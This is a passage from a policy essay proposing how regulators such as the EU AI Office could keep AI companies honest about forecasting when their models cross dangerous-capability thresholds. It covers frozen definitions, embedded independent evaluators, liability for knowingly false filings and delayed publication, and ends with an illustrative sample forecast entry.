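Individual forecasts need a fixed definition of the capability, or a company can move its date by rewriting the threshold. The simplest remedy is for the company to file the exact definition with its forecast, along with the tests and the passing score. If it later changed the definition, it would give its forecast under both versions. Suppose its median date was March 2028 before the change and is December 2028 under the new definition. If the date under the old definition is still March 2028, the rewording accounts for the entire nine-month difference.

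Medical researchers do something similar when they register a clinical trial's main outcome before the trial begins. Some still report a different outcome, but readers can see the change. A company that wants to keep its text secret could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if any word did. When the company later releases the text, anyone can check it against the code.

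A frozen definition can become a poor measure of danger as it ages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. If the definition also fixed the software, next year's test would understate what next year's model could do. It is better to freeze the tasks and the pass mark, and let the tester use the best software available at the time.

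Freezing a threshold doesn't stop a company from setting it absurdly high, though common questions would make that easier to spot. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticizes how little power the Office has over the definitions it enforces. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible, such as when they stop testing, without telling them what to choose. Freezing a threshold similarly exposes a company's choice without dictating it.

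### Letting an outsider decide

Judging by the earlier model, companies would announce that a threshold had been crossed sooner if delay were worse for them. Having an outsider decide when a threshold has been crossed limits delay directly. If an independent tester examines a company's best internal AI model every three months, a model that crosses the threshold at a random moment will wait six weeks on average for its next test, even if the company would prefer a longer delay.

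The closest thing to a trial of this is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team such access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact material in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

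OpenAI followed in mid-November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms protect an evaluator's conclusions better than its evidence. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its cross-company report, METR said that no redactions had mattered to its conclusions except those it marked. The subject may explain the difference,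 since evidence about the speed of AI research is valuable to rivals. Redaction is therefore likely to cause the most trouble for forecasts of automated research.

An evaluator can also judge a company's redactions. In a March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's unredacted text and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Such a review gives readers more than the company's word, though they still have to trust METR.

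The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that trust, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. However, METR (2026) publicly found in May that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, so these ties don't guarantee a favourable verdict.

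The complaint that a company can revoke an evaluator's authority is harder to answer. Neither company has given evaluators the power to make a determination. If one did, its incentive to end the arrangement would be strongest just before an unwelcome ruling. An evaluator deciding whether a forecast came true would therefore need a fixed term, and someone other than the company should choose the evaluator.

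The AI Office is already working on some of these arrangements. At a workshop in July, it proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Call for participants*, for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and raises the idea of rotating individual evaluators. The Office has also had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies.

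Staffing would be a constraint. Six evaluators at each of eight companies would total 48 people, about half the number that the Code's chairs recommended for the AI Office's entire safety unit. Quarterly tests of one or two thresholds would need fewer people, but the evaluators would still have to be qualified for jobs at the companies they were testing.

### Forecasts that resolve every few months

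Even a perfect resolver may have no forecasts to resolve for years. Companies could build a track record sooner by forecasting their own models' scores on a fixed set of tests every quarter. The second draft of the Code would have required something similar, in the form of milestones on the way to each tier.

The number of forecasting rounds affects how soon officials can detect understated forecasts more than the number of tests does. A company that forecasts eight test scores each quarter makes 32 forecasts a year, but one strong model can raise all eight scores at once. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, eight forecasts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would provide no more than two independent ones. Officials would need about two and a half years to detect a company that believes the probability is 60% but reports 40%, compared with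 about five years under the twice-yearly forecasts of four risks considered earlier.

A company's record of accurately forecasting test scores doesn't prove that its threshold dates are honest. It gains little by skewing a score forecast, but it could still skew the date that would oblige it to build safeguards. It could also train its models on the tests, so an outsider should keep the questions secret.

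Linking the two kinds of forecast partly solves the first problem. Suppose a company reports a 25% chance of passing a cyber threshold within a year. It also reports a 30% chance that a model will reach a certain score by April. It says that the chance of passing within the year will rise to 50% if a model reaches the score, and fall to 14% if none does. These figures fit together, because

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14% ≈ 25%

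If a model reaches the score in April and the company still reports 25%, the company has contradicted its own forecast. Officials can ask why long before anyone knows whether the original 25% was right.

### A second opinion filed on the same day

Fiscal councils check a government's forecasts against an outside view, and independent forecasters could do the same for AI companies. If both sides answered the same question in sealed filings on the same day, neither could copy the other. The comparison would mainly expose a company that persistently slants its forecasts. An unbiased company with inside knowledge should sometimes predict an earlier date than the outsiders and sometimes a later one. If each were equally likely and the forecasts were independent of one another, the company would have only about a 1% chance of predicting a later date in at least nine out of ten.

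That still wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the outsiders might tend to predict capabilities too early. They also know less than the company. Several of the public questions about Anthropic's thresholds attracted only two or three forecasters, so a regulator would have to pay for a serious panel, and could give some members confidential access to test results. The evaluator that resolves the forecast shouldn't sit on the panel, because it would be grading its own prediction.

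The AI Office may be able to supply part of this second opinion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November. Whoever wrote that review would be well placed to make a forecast, though the review itself is not one.

### Punishing lies but not mistakes

A company should be liable for filing a forecast date that its own staff didn't believe, but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. The American safe harbour for profit forecasts would be a usable starting point if it excluded knowing falsehoods, which several courts have allowed it to protect.

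It is hard to decide what a company believes. If five employees put the chance at 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%, a filing of 25% is fair and 20% is defensible, but 5% is below every internal estimate. Companies could attach the full list of estimates, without names, and explain any filing outside its range.

Omissions are harder to police than contradictions. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have complied with a rule against contradicting internal estimates, even though, according to Brinsa, the private version expressed more doubt. Requiring the company to disclose the spread of its estimates might have exposed the difference.

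Liability could also persuade managers to stop asking staff for written estimates, but the managers' plans would still reveal some of what they expected. Belfield suggests comparing the capabilities a company predicts with the expected length of its training run, the computing power and the amount of data. If these are inconsistent, officials have a reason to ask questions even if nobody wrote down a probability.

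Officials would need ways to find the evidence. The Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and employees can report a false filing if the law protects them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps.

### A review when a threshold comes early

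The forecasting mistake that matters most for safety is predicting a threshold too late, because people may not be ready when a model passes it. A regulator could therefore review a company's forecasting whenever a model passes a threshold before the company's 10th percentile date. Bank supervisors similarly look more closely at banks whose losses exceed their forecasts too often.

An honest, well-calibrated company would face such a review for one threshold in ten. Take a company that believes all dates in the next 24 months are equally likely. Its honest 10th percentile is 2.4 months away. If it adds 12 months to every date, it files 14.4 months instead, and there is a 60% chance that the threshold will be reached before then. If officials initially think that one company in five delays its dates this much, reaching the threshold before the filed date should raise their estimate that this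 company did so from 20% to 60%. That would justify requesting the company's internal estimates, but not fining it.

A company could avoid every review by setting the 10th percentile of its forecast at next month. To discourage this, the regulator could also require the company to have safeguards ready by that date or explain why it doesn't. Choosing an early date would then mean extra work for the company, which would still risk a review if it chose a late one.

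This trigger shouldn't be used alone, because a company whose model passes the threshold two weeks before the 10th percentile date could avoid the review by waiting two weeks to announce it. The review works only if someone outside the company decides when the model passed.

### Who should see the dates

Publishing the forecasts would let thousands of people check them, whereas the AI Office may have only a few staff to do so. Others could also prepare for a new model if they knew when to expect it, including the schools, job centres and evaluators Belfield mentions.

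But investors and rivals would also see public dates. Investors may reward bold claims about automated research, and rivals may try to beat an early date. Belfield notes that companies fear competitors will change their plans in response. Some frameworks already have clauses that let a company go further if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories in July that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A worried executive could use a rival's forecast to argue for moving faster, even though a forecast isn't a release.

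According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR warns in a preliminary note that companies required to disclose risks may avoid looking for them, and may leak competitive information. To address both problems, METR suggests sharing different amounts of information with governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries.

Delaying publication of the full forecasts could preserve most of the benefits of publicity. Each company would file its full forecast with the AI Office and publish only its hash. The Office would publish pooled results within weeks. The full forecast would become public when a model passed the threshold, or after two years if none had. By then rivals would learn little useful about the company's plans, but outsiders could still grade the forecast and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

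The public would get the individual dates too late to act on them. Officials could partly make up for this by privately warning the people who need to prepare, such as power grid operators if a company forecasts at least a 10% chance of reaching a cyber threshold within a year. Companies would still be somewhat tempted to impress investors, because their forecasts would eventually be public. A longer delay may be sensible for forecasts about automated research, where that temptation is strongest.

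### A complete entry

The invented entry below combines these designs for a cyber threshold. It uses the probabilities from the fuller of the two filings compared earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | 15 January 2027 with the AI Office; hash published the same day |
| Threshold | A model completes at least 20 of 40 secret hacking tasks that each take professionals about 80 hours. It gets one try at each, with the best software available to the tester |
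| Position today | Our best model completes 3 of the 40 |
| Chance by 15 January 2028 | 25% |
| Percentiles | 10th: 15 July 2027; 50th: 15 September 2028; 90th: 15 January 2031 |
| Reasoning | Our model succeeds half the time at tasks of 5 hours, and this length doubles every 5 months. Reaching 80 hours takes four doublings, or 20 months |
| Assumptions | Our computing power doubles in 2027, and the share of training on hacking stays the same |
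| Main uncertainty | The doubling time. If it is 3.5 months, the median is 14 months away; if it is 7 months, 28 |
| Early check | 30% chance that a model completes at least 7 tasks by 15 April 2027. If so, the chance by January 2028 rises to 50%; if not, it falls to 14% |
| Internal estimates of the 12-month chance | 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 45% |
| Independent panel | 35%, sealed until both forecasts were in |
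| Safeguards | A 12-month security upgrade, begun on 1 September 2026. If a model passes before the upgrade is finished, only the staff testing it may use it |
| Resolver | An evaluator chosen by the AI Office tests our most capable internal model every three months. The date that counts is when we first had the version that passed |
| Changes | If we redefine the tier, we keep forecasting under this text as well |
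| Review trigger | A model passes before 15 July 2027, or the evaluator loses access |
| Publication | In full when a model passes, or on 15 January 2029 |

An official could act on this entry the day it arrives. The security upgrade will be ready on 1 September 2027, almost seven weeks after the 10th percentile date of 15 July. The company is therefore late under the rule that treats being a month late as nine times as bad as being a month early. The official can see this without knowing whether 15 July is the right date.

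The test would be expensive and imprecise. Having one professional attempt each task would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, before anyone tested a model. With only 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% would pass by luck about 13% of the time, and it would get another chance each quarter. The evaluator should therefore confirm a narrow pass on a second set of tasks, which would make the test even more expensive.
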